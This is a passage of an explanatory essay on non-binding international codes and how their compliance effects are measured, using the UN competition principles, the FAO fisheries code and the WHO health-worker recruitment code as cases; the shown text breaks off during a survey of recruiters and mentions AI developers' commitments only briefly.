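# Non-binding international codes without a court: what they achieve, what mediation adds, and whether they can bind frontier AI developers

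## What a non-binding code is and how its effect is measured

A non-binding international code is a written standard of conduct that states or companies accept without taking on a legal duty to obey it. Such codes exist for competition policy, fishing, the recruitment of health workers, the marketing of baby milk, the conduct of multinational companies and the launching of ballistic missiles. Since 2023, the developers of the most capable general-purpose AI models have agreed to several more. No court hears complaints under these codes. A government or company that disregards one may have to explain its conduct or attend talks, with or without a mediator. Scholars of international law and political science have long disagreed about whether that is enough to change behavior. Much of the disagreement is about how much of the good conduct that follows a code would have occurred without it, which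 is hard to measure.

Lawyers call these texts "soft law". Thürer (2009), in *Soft Law*, treats the term as more of a catchword than a clearly defined legal concept, but he gives it four features. Soft law expresses shared expectations about international conduct; states or other subjects of international law create it; it has not passed through all the stages of formal law-making; and it is still close enough to law to have some legal effects. His standard example is the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which the UN General Assembly adopted in 1948 as a mere recommendation and which later became the basis for binding treaties. Thürer's definition leaves out the codes that companies write for themselves. A wider usage that also counts companies' public commitments is more convenient when AI developers are among the parties.

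### Obligation, precision and delegation

*The Concept of Legalization* (Abbott, Keohane and colleagues, 2000) assesses international texts on three dimensions rather than a single scale from weak to strong. Obligation means that a rule legally binds the parties, so their behaviour is subject to the rules and procedures of international law. Precision is the degree to which the rule unambiguously defines the conduct it requires or forbids. Delegation means that third parties have authority to interpret and apply the rule, resolve disputes about it and possibly make further rules. Each dimension is a matter of degree and can vary independently of the others.

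Their examples show that bindingness, precision and the authority given to third parties can vary independently. The 1963 treaty against nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water is binding and quite precise, but gives almost no authority to any third party. The 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer is also binding, but most of its commitments are so general that a state would have trouble breaking them. By contrast, the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, in which the Cold War blocs set out principles for security and human rights in Europe, is moderately precise but explicitly not binding. So a non-binding text need not be vague, and a treaty is not necessarily more demanding than a declaration, since the same words could appear in either.

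Abbott and colleagues observe that states almost never delegate judicial or near-judicial authority under a text with low legal obligation. When they delegate anything under such a text, it is usually administrative work. The lack of a court is therefore normal for a non-binding code, not a drafting mistake. Abbott and colleagues also deliberately leave compliance out of their definition of a "hard" rule. If a rule counted as hard only when states obeyed it, nobody could test whether hardness makes states obey.

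### From consultation to adjudication

When two parties disagree about whether one of them has followed a code, they can choose among procedures that differ in how much an outsider may do. Suppose two countries, Norland and Sudmark, share a river and have both accepted a code calling for "timely" notice of chemical spills. A plant in Norland leaks solvent on a Friday night. Norland's notice reaches Sudmark on Monday, after a town downstream has drunk the water for two days.

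In consultation, the two governments talk alone. Sudmark complains, Norland replies that notice on the next working day is timely, and the dispute goes no further unless one of them wants something from the other. In mediation, a neutral third party leads the talks, such as a retired river engineer whom both sides trust. She meets each delegation separately, learns that Norland has no duty officer at weekends and is embarrassed about it, and steers the two towards a shared emergency telephone line, though she cannot impose it. In conciliation, she can also draft her own terms, perhaps notice within twelve hours and a Norland contribution to the town's water testing, but either government may refuse them.

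In adjudication, by contrast, a court or tribunal decides what "timely" means and whether Norland has broken the rule, even if Norland disagrees. This is possible only if the rule is binding and both countries have accepted the court's jurisdiction. Chayes and Chayes (1993) point out in *On Compliance* that such compulsory settlement is not generally available between states, even under treaties.

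Every procedure short of adjudication lets Norland end the dispute without a ruling that it did wrong. The town is probably better off with the telephone line than with a judgment, but the settlement leaves the meaning of "timely" open and includes no finding about the leak. The number of successful mediations is therefore poor evidence of how often the parties keep to the code.

### Why follow a rule that nobody enforces

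Coordination is the simplest reason parties follow a non-binding code. With many technical standards, each party gains from doing what the others do, so it will follow the standard as long as it expects them to. Such codes need little enforcement. Compliance is harder to secure when a party would gain by breaking the rule while others keep it.

Reputation may help there. *Rules for the Global Economy* (Gordon 1999), an OECD working paper on company codes, reports a survey of major British companies about what had influenced their ethics programmes. The wish to protect or improve their reputation came first, governance guidelines (with the legal risks they are meant to control) second, and values third. Companies ranked pressure from stakeholders well below all three, which is a little odd, since a company's reputation presumably depends on what others think of it. The survey records only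 managers' own accounts of their motives. For states, Thürer expects condemnation to be slower and milder when the broken norm is soft, though he adds that a particular soft norm can be better obeyed than hard ones.

Another mechanism is persuasion, which Chayes and Chayes call "jawboning" and regard as the characteristic form of enforcement between states. A government under suspicion has to give reasons. Other governments challenge those reasons until it must either conform or defy the rule openly, which even powerful states find uncomfortable. Their main example is a Soviet radar at Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. The 1972 treaty on anti-missile defences required such radars to be on the edge of the national territory, but this one was some seven hundred kilometres from the nearest border. After years of insisting that the radar only tracked objects in space, the Soviet government admitted the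 breach and agreed to remove it. However, the United States had also made progress on further arms agreements depend on the outcome, so argument was not the only pressure.

Domestic pressure comes from people inside the country who can quote the government's promise back to it. Chayes and Chayes credit human rights agreements, among which they discuss the non-binding Helsinki Final Act, with helping to set off the revolutions of the 1980s in Eastern Europe and Latin America, but they do not try to separate the agreements' effect from other causes.

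Finally, a party may volunteer in order to avoid something worse. When American steelmakers pressed the Nixon administration for protection, Japanese producers agreed to limit their sales in the United States. The United States imposed no quota, but the producers might well have expected one if they had refused. Gordon likewise reads many North American company codes as defences against litigation. In such cases the threat of law accounts for part of the good conduct, which may not outlast the threat. Gordon is more hopeful about the longer run. She thinks voluntary efforts build the consensus and expertise that any later binding rules would need.

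### Two readings of high compliance

Most states seem to keep most of their agreements. Scholars have disagreed, in a well-known debate, about what follows from this, but both sides were writing about binding treaties.

Chayes and Chayes assume that states have a general propensity to comply. They acknowledge that nobody can prove this. For example, they see no clear way to weigh Iraq's respect for the borders of Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia against its invasions of Iran and Kuwait. They adopt the assumption because it is useful to people who want to improve compliance, and they give three reasons to find it plausible. Officials don't have the time to keep reconsidering whether to comply, so they follow the existing rule. Long negotiations fit a treaty to its parties' interests. Governments also feel obliged to keep the treaties they make.

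When states fall short, it is usually for reasons other than a decision to cheat. The text may be ambiguous, as "timely" was for Norland. The state may lack the capacity to comply. Four years after the signing of the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on ozone-destroying chemicals, only about half its members had fully met their duty to report consumption, and most of the rest were developing countries without the necessary expertise. The change may also take years, so an assessment at a single point in time can mislead. The remedies are clearer rules, better ways of resolving disputes, technical and financial help, and openness about who is doing what. Treaties can survive an "acceptable" level of deviance, just as American police tolerate average motorway speeds perhaps ten miles an hour over the limit.

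The argument depends heavily on the claim that wilful breach is infrequent, and the support for that claim is thin. Chayes and Chayes appeal to general familiarity with foreign affairs. They also cite a survey by the political scientist Robert Keohane, who found only forty theoretically interesting cases in two centuries of American foreign relations where it was seriously in question whether to honour an inconvenient commitment.

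Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, accept that compliance is generally good and that enforcement has had little to do with it, but deny that enforcement is therefore unnecessary. They give the example of a school board member who wants to know whether cutting rehearsals has harmed her district's orchestras. She attends fifteen concerts at home and fifteen in a district that made no cuts, counts equally few mistakes in both, and concludes that rehearsals are a waste of money. But the orchestras with fewer rehearsals may have switched to easier pieces. States likewise choose their treaties, and will rarely spend years negotiating one they expect to violate continually.

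Counting violations is therefore not enough. One also has to know what Downs and colleagues call an agreement's "depth of cooperation", the extent to which it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. As a baseline they suggest either the state of affairs at signing or a projection of the earlier trend, and they admit that both are crude. By this test several celebrated agreements look shallow. The first Soviet-American strategic arms agreement of 1972 froze the number of land-based missile launchers at roughly the existing level, and most of the cuts in ozone-destroying emissions came before states had ratified the Montreal Protocol. Deeper agreements increase the gain from cheating and so, in their game-theoretic model, need heavier punishment to sustain them. They also dispute that violations are mostly innocent. The naval treaty of the 1920s allowed converted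 aircraft carriers of up to 33,000 tons, but the United States built two of nearly 36,000, an excess that is hard to attribute to ambiguity in the treaty.

Both camps discuss the case of oil tankers. From 1954, international limits on the oil that tankers could discharge at sea had little success, because nobody could watch the captains. In 1978 the rules changed to require separate ballast tanks in new ships, and compliance became almost perfect. Chayes and Chayes stress that shipping authorities could easily check for a tank, while Downs and colleagues stress that ports could bar or detain a ship without the right certificate, which would cost the operator about $20,000 a day. Inspection became easier and penalties became heavier at the same time, so the case cannot show which change raised compliance. It does suggest that rules work better when they require visible equipment than when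 they limit conduct that nobody observes.

The sceptics, Downs and colleagues, also concede that some deep arms treaties of the late Cold War had no enforcement provisions, although they wonder how much those treaties demanded of a Soviet system that was about to disappear. And they accept that changes in technology, prices, domestic politics and ideas have produced more compliance than dispute resolution and enforcement combined.

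Neither argument applies unchanged to a non-binding code. Part of Chayes and Chayes's case rests on the belief that treaties must be kept, and the drafters of a code have deliberately chosen not to rely on that belief. The orchestra problem probably gets worse, because signing a code is a small burden and a party that already behaves as the text requires has good reason to sign and get credit for it.

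### Compliance and the compliance effect

Compliance is conduct that matches the code, whatever caused it. The compliance effect is the part of that conduct that would not have occurred without the code. Suppose that 100 states sign a code and 80 of them then do what it requires. If 70 would have done so anyway, then

compliance effect = 80% − 70% = 10 percentage points.

The code improved the conduct of 10 of the 30 signatories that would not have complied without it. Suppose that 40 of 100 signatories comply with a stricter code, and that only 5 would have done so without it. Its compliance rate is half the first code's (40% against 80%), but its effect is three and a half times as large (35 percentage points against 10). Ranking the two codes by compliance would therefore put the less effective one first.

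An agreement may change conduct without solving the problem it addresses. Chayes and Chayes recall that members of the international whaling convention kept fully to their quotas, but the whale population still crashed because the quotas were too high.

Nobody can observe the figure of 70, so researchers have to use a substitute, usually the conduct of non-signatories or the conduct of signatories before the code. In the example, another 100 states never signed, and 30 of them behave as the code requires. Before the code, 55 of the future signatories and 20 of the others behaved that way. The true effect is still 10 points.

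| Comparison | Calculation | Apparent effect | Source of the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signatories against non-signatories | 80 − 30 | 50 points | Without the code, signatories would still have led by 70 to 30 |
| Signatories before and after | 80 − 55 | 25 points | Signatories were already on course to rise from 55 to 70 |
| Change among signatories minus change among non-signatories | (80 − 55) − (30 − 20) | 15 points | Signatories were improving faster in any case |

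The 40 surplus points in the top row are a selection effect, because the signatories were already willing to behave well. Comparing signatories with their own past removes that difference, but it also counts everything else that changed in the meantime, such as cheaper technology or a new government, as an effect of the code. Subtracting the non-signatories' change from the signatories' change is better than either comparison, but it is right only if both groups would have changed by the same amount without the code. Comparisons can also understate the effect. If non-signatories copy the code, comparing signatories with them makes the code look weaker than it is, and if conduct was getting worse beforehand, a code that only stopped the decline will appear to have done nothing.

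If the parties wrote a code to suit themselves, even a correct estimate of its effect from these comparisons is weak evidence of how they would treat a stricter one. Experiments and studies of many agreements can show somewhat more, but for a single code often only the simple comparisons are available. When a code covers only ten companies, one company's change of mind moves the compliance rate by ten percentage points. With so few companies, it is more informative to look for direct evidence of the code's effect, such as a plan that a company dropped after an objection under the code, or a change in the exact practice the code names but not in similar ones.

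Assessing any code involves asking what it requires and how far that is from what the parties were already doing. It also involves asking whom the code applies to, because a code may have excellent compliance even though the most important actors have not signed it. It matters who checks compliance, since a party that reports on its own conduct can leave out the awkward parts. It also matters who mediates, if anyone does, and what happens after a breach. Finally, one has to ask whether anyone has measured conduct, results, or only the number of reports submitted.

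## The UN competition principles: consultation with no power to judge

In 1980 the UN General Assembly adopted a code against what diplomats then called restrictive business practices, such as price-fixing between rivals, rigged tenders and the abuse of a dominant market position. Its official title begins "Set of Multilaterally Agreed Equitable Principles and Rules", and competition lawyers call it "the Set". It is the only competition code with worldwide agreement, and is administered by the UN Conference on Trade and Development (UNCTAD), which works on trade and the needs of developing countries. Governments have barely used its procedure for disagreements, but the number of countries with a competition law has risen from 24 in 1980 to about 140, and UNCTAD gives the Set some of the credit.

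### The dispute over a binding text

The Havana Charter of 1948 had a chapter of international rules on restrictive business practices but never took effect, and another UN attempt at such rules failed in the 1950s. Developing countries revived the idea in the 1970s. They wanted to restrain multinational companies, whose practices could shut domestic firms out of markets, according to a chapter by Rajan Dhanjee, a consultant, in UNCTAD's *The United Nations Set of Principles and Rules on Competition* (2025). They expected an international code to strengthen their position in negotiations with those companies, to make rich countries accept developing countries' domestic controls, and to win rich countries' help. They therefore asked for a legally binding text.

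Western governments refused to accept binding rules, arguing that national laws and enforcement differed too much and that voluntary principles could still influence opinion and the behaviour of most companies. The US Justice Department's negotiator expected officials to exchange information, get to know one another and gradually converge on the approaches that most countries already used. The General Assembly adopted the principles by consensus, as recommendations.

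Developing countries got some concessions. Under the principles, governments should consider these countries' development needs when controlling restrictive practices, for instance by allowing for new domestic industries. But the rules exclude most dealings between a parent company and its subsidiaries, which developing countries had wanted to include. The rules also exempt agreements between governments, under a clause meant to protect both OPEC, the oil producers' organization, and the "voluntary" export limits that rich countries imposed on their suppliers.

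Some early critics thought the Set was unimportant because it had no legal force. Dhanjee replies that governments would either have rejected a binding version or weakened it with vague language and reservations. He adds that a treaty could not have set standards for companies directly, because international law generally binds states, not firms. His first point is a guess about a negotiation that never happened, but later events give it some support. They suggest that governments' willingness to accept binding rules depended on whose conduct the rules would bind. When other governments proposed a binding competition agreement at the World Trade Organization (WTO), a number of developing countries opposed it. According to the economist Frédéric Jenny, writing in the same UNCTAD volume, they distrusted its promoters and felt more comfortable with the voluntary framework they already had.

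### Duties of companies and states

UNCTAD's *The United Nations Set of Principles and Rules on Competition* (2000) says that companies should obey the competition laws of every country in which they operate and give the authorities the information they need, unless another country's law or public policy prevents disclosure. It also says that rivals should not fix prices, rig tenders, divide up markets or customers, share out sales quotas or jointly refuse to supply an importer. Under the same rules, dominant companies should not abuse their position, for example by selling below cost to destroy competitors or by fixing the price at which buyers abroad resell their exports.

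The list is fairly precise, but each item comes with conditions that a company's lawyers could dispute. If two fertilizer makers agree that one will sell only in East Africa and the other only in West Africa, they are dividing markets, which is on the list. But their agreement conflicts with the Set only if it also limits access to markets or otherwise "unduly" restrains competition, and is at least likely to harm international trade and the development of poorer countries. If both makers have the same parent company, the rule on agreements between rivals does not apply. And if a dominant maker acts alone, anyone judging whether it has abused its position should consider whether national laws usually accept such conduct.

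Under the UN competition principles, states should adopt competition laws, enforce them effectively and apply them on the same basis to all enterprises. They should share information, and those with more experience should help others on request. States should also tell UNCTAD each year what they have done. UNCTAD publishes an annual report on developments in the field, but has no inspectors and depends largely on public information and on what governments choose to send.

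### A consultation, step by step

Suppose an East African government suspects the two fertilizer makers, both headquartered in the same European country. Under section F of the Set, it may request a consultation with that country's government "with a view to finding a mutually acceptable solution". Any state may request a consultation, though the clause mentions developing countries in particular. Neither the farmers who overpay for fertilizer nor a rival company may request one.

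The European government should then give the request "full consideration", but it does not have to agree to talks and has no deadline. If it is willing, the two governments settle the subject and procedure, then meet "at an appropriate time". They may ask UNCTAD for conference facilities, but nobody from UNCTAD leads the discussion, so this is consultation rather than mediation. If both governments agree, they may write a joint report on the talks for UNCTAD's annual review. A review conference in 1990 added that the government receiving a request should take whatever remedial action it considers appropriate, on a voluntary basis and considering its own legitimate interests. The European government could therefore investigate the makers under its own law, or decide that no action was appropriate.

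If the European government refuses to talk, the procedure ends. The East African government can still prosecute under its own law, if it has one and can get the evidence. It can also raise the general issue at the yearly meeting of an intergovernmental expert group. But under section G, that group may not "act like a tribunal" or judge how a particular government or company has behaved over a specific business transaction. It should also keep out of disputes between the companies in a transaction. The group can therefore study fertilizer markets and recommend better laws to everyone, but it cannot find that these two makers divided Africa between them or that the European government was wrong to refuse.

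### One known consultation

According to UNCTAD's *Roles of Possible Dispute Mediation Mechanisms and Alternative Arrangements* (2006), states had used this procedure only once. In the mid-1980s a developing country objected to a pharmaceutical company's ban on exports of medicines that another firm made under its licence. The UNCTAD secretariat passed the request to the company's home government, which referred it to the company. The company explained the ban, and its explanation went back to the complaining country. The expert group heard about the matter informally.

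Nobody kept a record of that discussion, and UNCTAD's own publications give conflicting accounts of the case. According to the 2006 study, the ban stopped exports from a neighbouring country to the complaining country, while in Dhanjee's account it stopped exports in the other direction. It is therefore unclear whether the government was acting for patients who could not import the medicines or for manufacturers who could not sell them. Neither account mentions any change in the company's conduct.

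Dhanjee knows of no other consultation before recent years. Governments do not have to report their talks, so some may have gone unnoticed, but a procedure in regular use would presumably have left more evidence.

The American negotiator, Davidow, offered some explanations soon after the Set's adoption. He said that an injured state does not depend entirely on help from the company's home country, and that most restrictive practices have either ended by the time they come to light or stop once they are discovered. He added that many governments deny responsibility for what "their" companies do abroad, or hesitate to restrain conduct that is probably legal at home. That last obstacle appeared at the first review conference in 1985, when developing countries asked rich countries to act against practices that damaged poorer countries' trade. The rich countries' competition authorities maintained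 that they had no power to regulate companies' conduct abroad. A government in the position of the East African one would thus be asking for help from officials who believed they had no authority to give it.

Making consultation under the Set legally binding would probably have changed little by itself. The WTO agreements on services and on intellectual property oblige members to consult about certain anticompetitive practices when another member asks, but the UNCTAD study of 2006 found that no member had used those procedures either. Several trade agreements provide for arbitration but exclude competition policy from it. The European Free Trade Association's agreements did so to stop arbitrators from questioning the decisions of national competition authorities. A 1995 recommendation of the OECD, the organization of mostly rich economies, offered conciliation in competition disputes, but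 the study found no use of conciliation or mediation anywhere in the field. (The separate OECD Guidelines address multinational companies and later added mediation.) Governments seem reluctant to involve outsiders in individual competition cases, whatever the legal status of the text.

### The 2020 guidance and the 2025 review

Efforts to revive the procedure began at the sixth review conference, where Costa Rica's competition commission proposed ways of holding the voluntary consultations (UNCTAD, 2020). Russia's competition authority proposed a discussion group in 2017. FAS Russia's *UNCTAD Approved the Guidelines and Procedures of International Cooperation* (2019) reports that the expert group approved a text in July 2019. A later review conference adopted the text in October 2020 as the Guiding Policies and Procedures.

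The guidance explains how competition authorities can cooperate on a case, from first contact and exchanging information to discussing the substance and a possible resolution. UNCTAD can put authorities in touch and act as a go-between. This is more than the meeting room offered in 1980, but according to UNCTAD, the conference recommended the guidance to states "on the premise that these are non-binding".

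Two authorities, South Africa's Competition Commission and the Eurasian Economic Commission, have since asked UNCTAD for help while investigating the abuse of a dominant position, according to UNCTAD's *Report on the implementation of the Set of Multilaterally Agreed Equitable Principles* (2025). The South African authority could not get information from a multinational's subsidiary, its parent company or the competition authority in the parent's home country. The Eurasian authority was investigating a company's app-store and advertising services. UNCTAD eventually obtained some information for it from one of two foreign authorities, but that information was already publicly available. Three other authorities drew on the guidance in their own requests for cooperation. When UNCTAD surveyed 36 authorities, however, most had not consulted it, had had no cross-border cases, had not needed cooperation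 or did not know the guidance existed.

The review conference of July 2025 left the consultation clause and the ban on judging unchanged. In the resolution printed in UNCTAD's *Report of the Ninth United Nations Conference to Review All Aspects* (2025), delegates asked states to ease cooperation between authorities and told the secretariat to keep promoting the guidance. They also requested an assessment of what UNCTAD's technical help had achieved, and recommended renaming the event the United Nations Conference on Competition and Consumer Protection and holding the next one in 2030. Money was evidently short, since the secretariat proposed suspending informal working groups until it had more resources.

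### Model law, training and peer review

The Set's provisions on legal and technical help have led to much more activity. UNCTAD maintains a model competition law, with commentaries that it updates as national laws change. It also advises governments on drafting and trains officials. Between 2021 and 2023, this work reached more than 2,600 people from over 150 institutions.

Since 2005 UNCTAD has also run voluntary peer reviews, which have covered 30 countries and one regional body, the West African Economic and Monetary Union. Independent experts study the country's competition law and the decisions made under it, then visit to interview officials, judges, companies and consumer groups. The country helps choose three reviewers, mostly from more experienced authorities, who discuss the experts' report with it at an international meeting. UNCTAD follows up with training when it can find the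 money. The experts pass judgement, but the country has invited them, and they assess its laws and institutions rather than a particular business transaction. The reviews therefore comply with the ban in section G.

Some countries have adopted reforms after their reviews. Malawi, reviewed in 2021, later adopted a rule that companies must wait for clearance before they merge. The Philippines went through a review in 2014 and passed its Competition Act in 2015. UNCTAD's 2025 assessment of the programme is favourable, as were two evaluations in 2014 and 2015, but it rests on survey replies from four countries and one regional body, all of which said the reviews had helped. Several things may have inclined them to answer favourably. They had volunteered for the reviews, which had given their competition authorities publicity and arguments for more powers, and they were answering the organization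 that ran the programme. A reform such as Malawi's, which matches a specific recommendation, is better evidence, although other advisers could have proposed the same rule.

### How much of the spread belongs to the Set

The largest effect claimed for the Set is the rise in the number of countries with competition laws, from 24 to about 140. Sources differ on the initial number (Jenny puts it at around 40 in the 1980s), but the growth is large on any count. Jenny says that many developing countries used the Set as the starting point for the scope and goals of their laws, and that the Set's importance is hard to overstate.

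Crediting the Set with all 116 additional countries would rely on a crude before-and-after comparison. Researchers can't make the usual improvement of comparing countries that signed with those that did not, because the General Assembly adopted the Set for everyone. They could compare countries that received a lot of help from UNCTAD with those that received little, but the help goes mainly to governments that ask for it, and these already want a law.

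The timing also suits other explanations. The big increase came not straight after 1980 but in the late 1980s and early 1990s, when many governments were opening their economies to foreign trade and investment. Slow persuasion could produce such a delay, but so could liberalization without any help from the Set. Trade agreements added pressure too. Albania told UNCTAD that its peer review had been useful, yet its competition authority plans its legal acts each year to fit the national plan for European integration and requests from the European Commission. The prospect of joining the European Union is presumably a stronger motive than a reviewer's report. A government that promised a competition law in return for a loan would also be among the 140, even if its officials had never read the Set.

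The content of the new laws also does little to separate these causes. Western negotiators had insisted that the Set's prohibitions resemble their own laws, so a statute copied from the Set would be similar to one copied from European law.

UNCTAD most plausibly had some effect where it worked with a government for years. Guatemala approved a competition law in 2024 after more than fifteen years of debate, and UNCTAD had advised the country for over a decade. In countries with few specialists, such help probably led to earlier and better laws. But there is no good reason to think it accounts for most of the 116.

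Even a correct count of new competition laws would not show whether multinational companies now treat developing countries better, which was the aim of seeking a binding text. South Africa was one of the 24 countries that already had a competition law in 1980. Four decades later, its competition authority still had to ask UNCTAD for help because a foreign parent company would not provide information.

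## The fisheries and health-worker codes: states report on themselves

Two other UN agencies collect information from governments more systematically than UNCTAD does. The Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) has had a code on fishing since 1995, and the World Health Organization (WHO) has had one on recruiting health workers from abroad since 2010. Every two or three years, each agency sends governments a questionnaire about their own conduct. AI companies answer similar questions about themselves under a G7 code. Neither UN code has an inspectorate or a tribunal, so a government that gives a flattering answer is unlikely to be challenged. But outside researchers have studied both codes, and their findings are much less favourable than the governments' replies.

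### What the fisheries code covers

FAO's members unanimously adopted the voluntary Code of Conduct for Responsible Fisheries when some of the world's most valuable fish stocks were in poor condition. Friedrich (2008), in *Legal Challenges of Nonbinding Instruments*, describes its scope as unusually wide. It applies to governments inside and outside FAO, to companies and to anyone else involved in fishing, and it covers everything from fleet management to fish farming, trade and research. The code leaves it to states and regional fisheries organizations to set quotas and decide who may fish where, which are the decisions that cause the worst conflicts.

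Article 7, on managing fisheries, is the core of the code. Under it, states should reduce excess fishing capacity, limit the catch of unwanted species, act against illegal fishing and be cautious when the science is uncertain. They should also set "reference points" for each stock. For example, a government managing a cod fishery might choose a target of 100,000 tonnes of fish in the sea and a lower limit of 40,000 tonnes, below which the stock could collapse. It should also decide in advance what it will do at the limit, such as closing the fishery, so that ministers do not have to start debating the response when the stock is already running out.

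Much of the code's wording is general, but FAO has added more precise texts. Four international plans of action deal with seabirds, sharks, fleet capacity and illegal fishing. The 2001 plan on illegal fishing specifies what information a fishing licence should contain. FAO's staff had also written fifteen sets of technical guidelines by mid-2007. All of these texts are non-binding too, so the fisheries code is a good example of how rules can be precise without being binding.

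### Replies without names

FAO sends its questionnaire to governments, regional fisheries bodies and non-governmental organizations, and its staff summarize the replies every two years for the Committee on Fisheries. The committee's members are government representatives, mostly from fisheries and agriculture ministries. They also approve the questionnaire's main content, so the ministries help choose the questions they will answer.

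Friedrich points out that FAO presents the replies so that nobody outside its secretariat can tell which state gave which answer. He attributes this to the code's non-binding status. This anonymity removes most of the pressure that might otherwise make a non-binding code work. Other governments cannot challenge an answer without knowing who gave it, and a fishing community cannot confront its government with the reply it gave. Friedrich still sees some value in the reporting, because it keeps the code on the agenda and reveals common problems. FAO has also helped Angola, Namibia, Vietnam and several other countries revise their fisheries laws.

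Even with anonymity, countries have not replied consistently. The number responding rose from 69 in 1999 to 105 in 2003, fell to 49 in 2005 and recovered to 70 in 2007. FAO had 189 member states at the time.

### Grading 53 countries by name

Tony Pitcher, a fisheries scientist at the University of British Columbia, led an attempt to grade governments individually. *Safe Conduct?* (Pitcher, Kalikoski and colleagues, 2008) gives the full results, and *Nature* published a short version in February 2009. The conservation group WWF helped pay for the work, and one of its staff was a co-author.

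The team examined the 53 countries with the largest marine catches, which together made up over 95% of the reported world total. They turned the 46 clauses of Article 7 into 44 questions and scored each country from 0 to 10 on each question, using laws, published research, official reports and local contacts. On the question about estimating reference points, a country that had applied a standard older method to one or two fisheries would normally get no more than 3, while a country that had applied it to most of its fisheries could get up to 6. Canada got 9 for assessing most of its fisheries with the latest methods. Independent experts checked most of the country reports, and the team published the reports and invited corrections.

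No country reached 70%, the team's threshold for "good". Only Norway, the United States, Canada, Australia, Iceland and Namibia came within the margin of error of 60%, a "passable" score. Twenty-eight countries failed with scores below 40%, and together they landed more than 40% of the world's marine catch (Common Dreams, 2009). Over 90% of the 53 countries were failing to deal with excess fishing capacity, which the team considered one of the code's most important recommendations.

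The thresholds are the team's own, and a more lenient grader might have passed more countries. The scores also depend on judgements about how much credit to give a government for partial efforts. But changing the thresholds would not alter the ranking or the comparison between rules and practice. Of the 44 questions, 25 concerned a country's intentions, as shown by its laws, plans and objectives, and 19 concerned what it did in practice. Nineteen countries failed on intentions and 28 on practice, and practice scores averaged about 8 percentage points lower.

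That gap is smaller than one might expect. The average country scored barely above the fail mark overall, nearly 30 points short of "good", so most of the shortfall was already present in the written rules. Many governments had not adopted the code's rules, although changing a law is easier than changing what happens at sea.

### Good government or a good code?

States with higher overall scores also tended to do better on four independent measures of the quality of government and environmental policy, including the World Bank's governance indicators and Transparency International's index of perceived corruption. This fits Chayes and Chayes's view that states often break rules because they lack the capacity to follow them. Legal Planet's *Irresponsible fisheries* (2009) draws the same lesson from the *Nature* article.

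Capacity is only part of the explanation. Most rich European countries had disappointing scores, which Pitcher and his colleagues blame on the low political priority of fisheries. Namibia, a developing country, ranked in the top six. Malaysia scored about as well overall as many European countries, though it failed on 19 of the 44 questions.

The link with good government also makes it harder to credit the code. A country with honest officials and competent scientists would probably manage its fish fairly well without any text from FAO. Nobody had scored the same 53 countries in 1995, so there is no baseline, and almost every country had accepted the code, so there is no useful comparison group outside it. The scores therefore measure compliance but provide very little evidence of how much of it the code caused. Pitcher and colleagues observe that much national fisheries law written after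 1995 reflects the code's recommendations, and they count this as a success. This is some evidence that the code influenced legislation, at least where the wording matches.

It is unclear whether better scores lead to more fish. More than half of the countries scored two or less on the use of limit reference points, and the team says that most stocks in all of these countries were very heavily overexploited. This is consistent with the code's measures protecting fish, but overfishing may also be worse in those countries because they have weaker governments or more people who depend on fishing. A fairer test would need more than one round of scores. It would compare stocks in countries whose scores improved with stocks elsewhere, over enough years for the fish to recover. Friedrich cites an FAO estimate from about the same period that half of the world's stocks were fully exploited and another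 quarter were overexploited or depleted. That estimate does not show whether the code helped either, because stocks might have been in a worse state without it.

### The parts that became binding

Pitcher and his colleagues recommended that rich countries direct fisheries aid towards putting the code into practice, and that governments consider turning Article 7 into a binding treaty. These recommendations roughly match the two sides of the academic debate about compliance.

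Some of the code's content was also in two treaties from about the same time. The Compliance Agreement of 1993 deals with fishing vessels on the high seas, and the UN Fish Stocks Agreement of 1995 covers stocks that straddle national boundaries or migrate over long distances. The code extended many of their rules to states that had not joined them. By 2007, only 35 states had ratified the first treaty and 65 the second. China, Indonesia, Peru and Chile were among the big fishing nations that had not ratified the second. Nearly all governments accepted the voluntary code, but many evidently did not want to be legally bound by the same rules.

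FAO's members approved the Port State Measures Agreement in 2009, and it came into force in 2016. It made binding some of the measures in the 2001 plan against illegal fishing. Its parties must deny the use of their ports to foreign vessels that have fished illegally. Similarly, under the rules on oil tankers, a port could detain a ship without the right certificate. Port controls can affect vessels that ignore the fisheries code far out at sea, because they still have to unload their catch somewhere. However, the treaty covers only a narrow part of the code. It does nothing about governments that legally license too many boats, the failure Pitcher's team found almost everywhere.

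### The recruitment code and its questionnaire

Rich countries employ large numbers of doctors and nurses who trained in poorer ones. In May 2010, after six years of talks, WHO's members adopted the Global Code of Practice on the International Recruitment of Health Personnel. Under the code, governments should discourage active recruitment from developing countries with critical shortages of health workers, try to train enough staff of their own, and treat foreign and domestic staff alike. Rich countries should also help strengthen the health systems that supply them with staff. The code's restrictions apply to recruiters, and health workers remain free to emigrate.

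Since 2020 WHO has published a list of countries that need particular support and protection from recruitment. The 2023 edition lists 55 countries. Each WHO member is supposed to appoint a national authority and report every three years. In the latest round, according to WHO's *Health and care workforce* (2025), 173 of 194 members had appointed an authority, but only 86 had sent a report by the end of September 2024.

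| Round | Countries replying to FAO | Countries replying to WHO |
|---|---|---|
| First | 69 (1999) | 56 (2012–13) |
| Second | 103 (2001) | 74 (2015–16) |
| Third | 105 (2003) | 80 (2018–19) |
| Fourth | 49 (2005) | 80 (2021–22) |
| Fifth | 70 (2007) | 86 (2024–25) |

A record number of countries reported in the fifth WHO round, but the set of reporting countries keeps changing. Twenty-eight that reported in the fourth round had not reported in the fifth by that date, while 34 that missed the fourth had. Eight of the ten main destination countries reported, but only 16 of the 55 countries on the protected list, which the code was meant to help, did so.

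Reporting rates are higher under binding health agreements. After 18 years, 99% of states were reporting under the International Health Regulations, which deal with outbreaks and other health emergencies, and 74% under the tobacco control treaty. WHO attributes this to compulsory reporting and to dedicated money and staff, which the recruitment code lacks. The comparison cannot separate the effect of the legal duty from that of the money and staff. It also covers only whether states send reports, not whether they obey the rules.

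### Asking the people who recruit

The first outside test of the recruitment code was *Empirical impact evaluation of the WHO Global Code of Practice* (Edge and Hoffman, 2013), a survey of people in Australia, Canada, the United Kingdom and the United States, the English-speaking rich countries with the most migrant doctors and nurses. Edge and Hoffman emailed nine questions, eight of them open-ended, to 334 people who regulated, made policy on or carried out international recruitment. The survey ran from January to March 2011, and 42 people replied. Thirty worked in civil society (which here included universities and unions), eight in the private sector and four in government.

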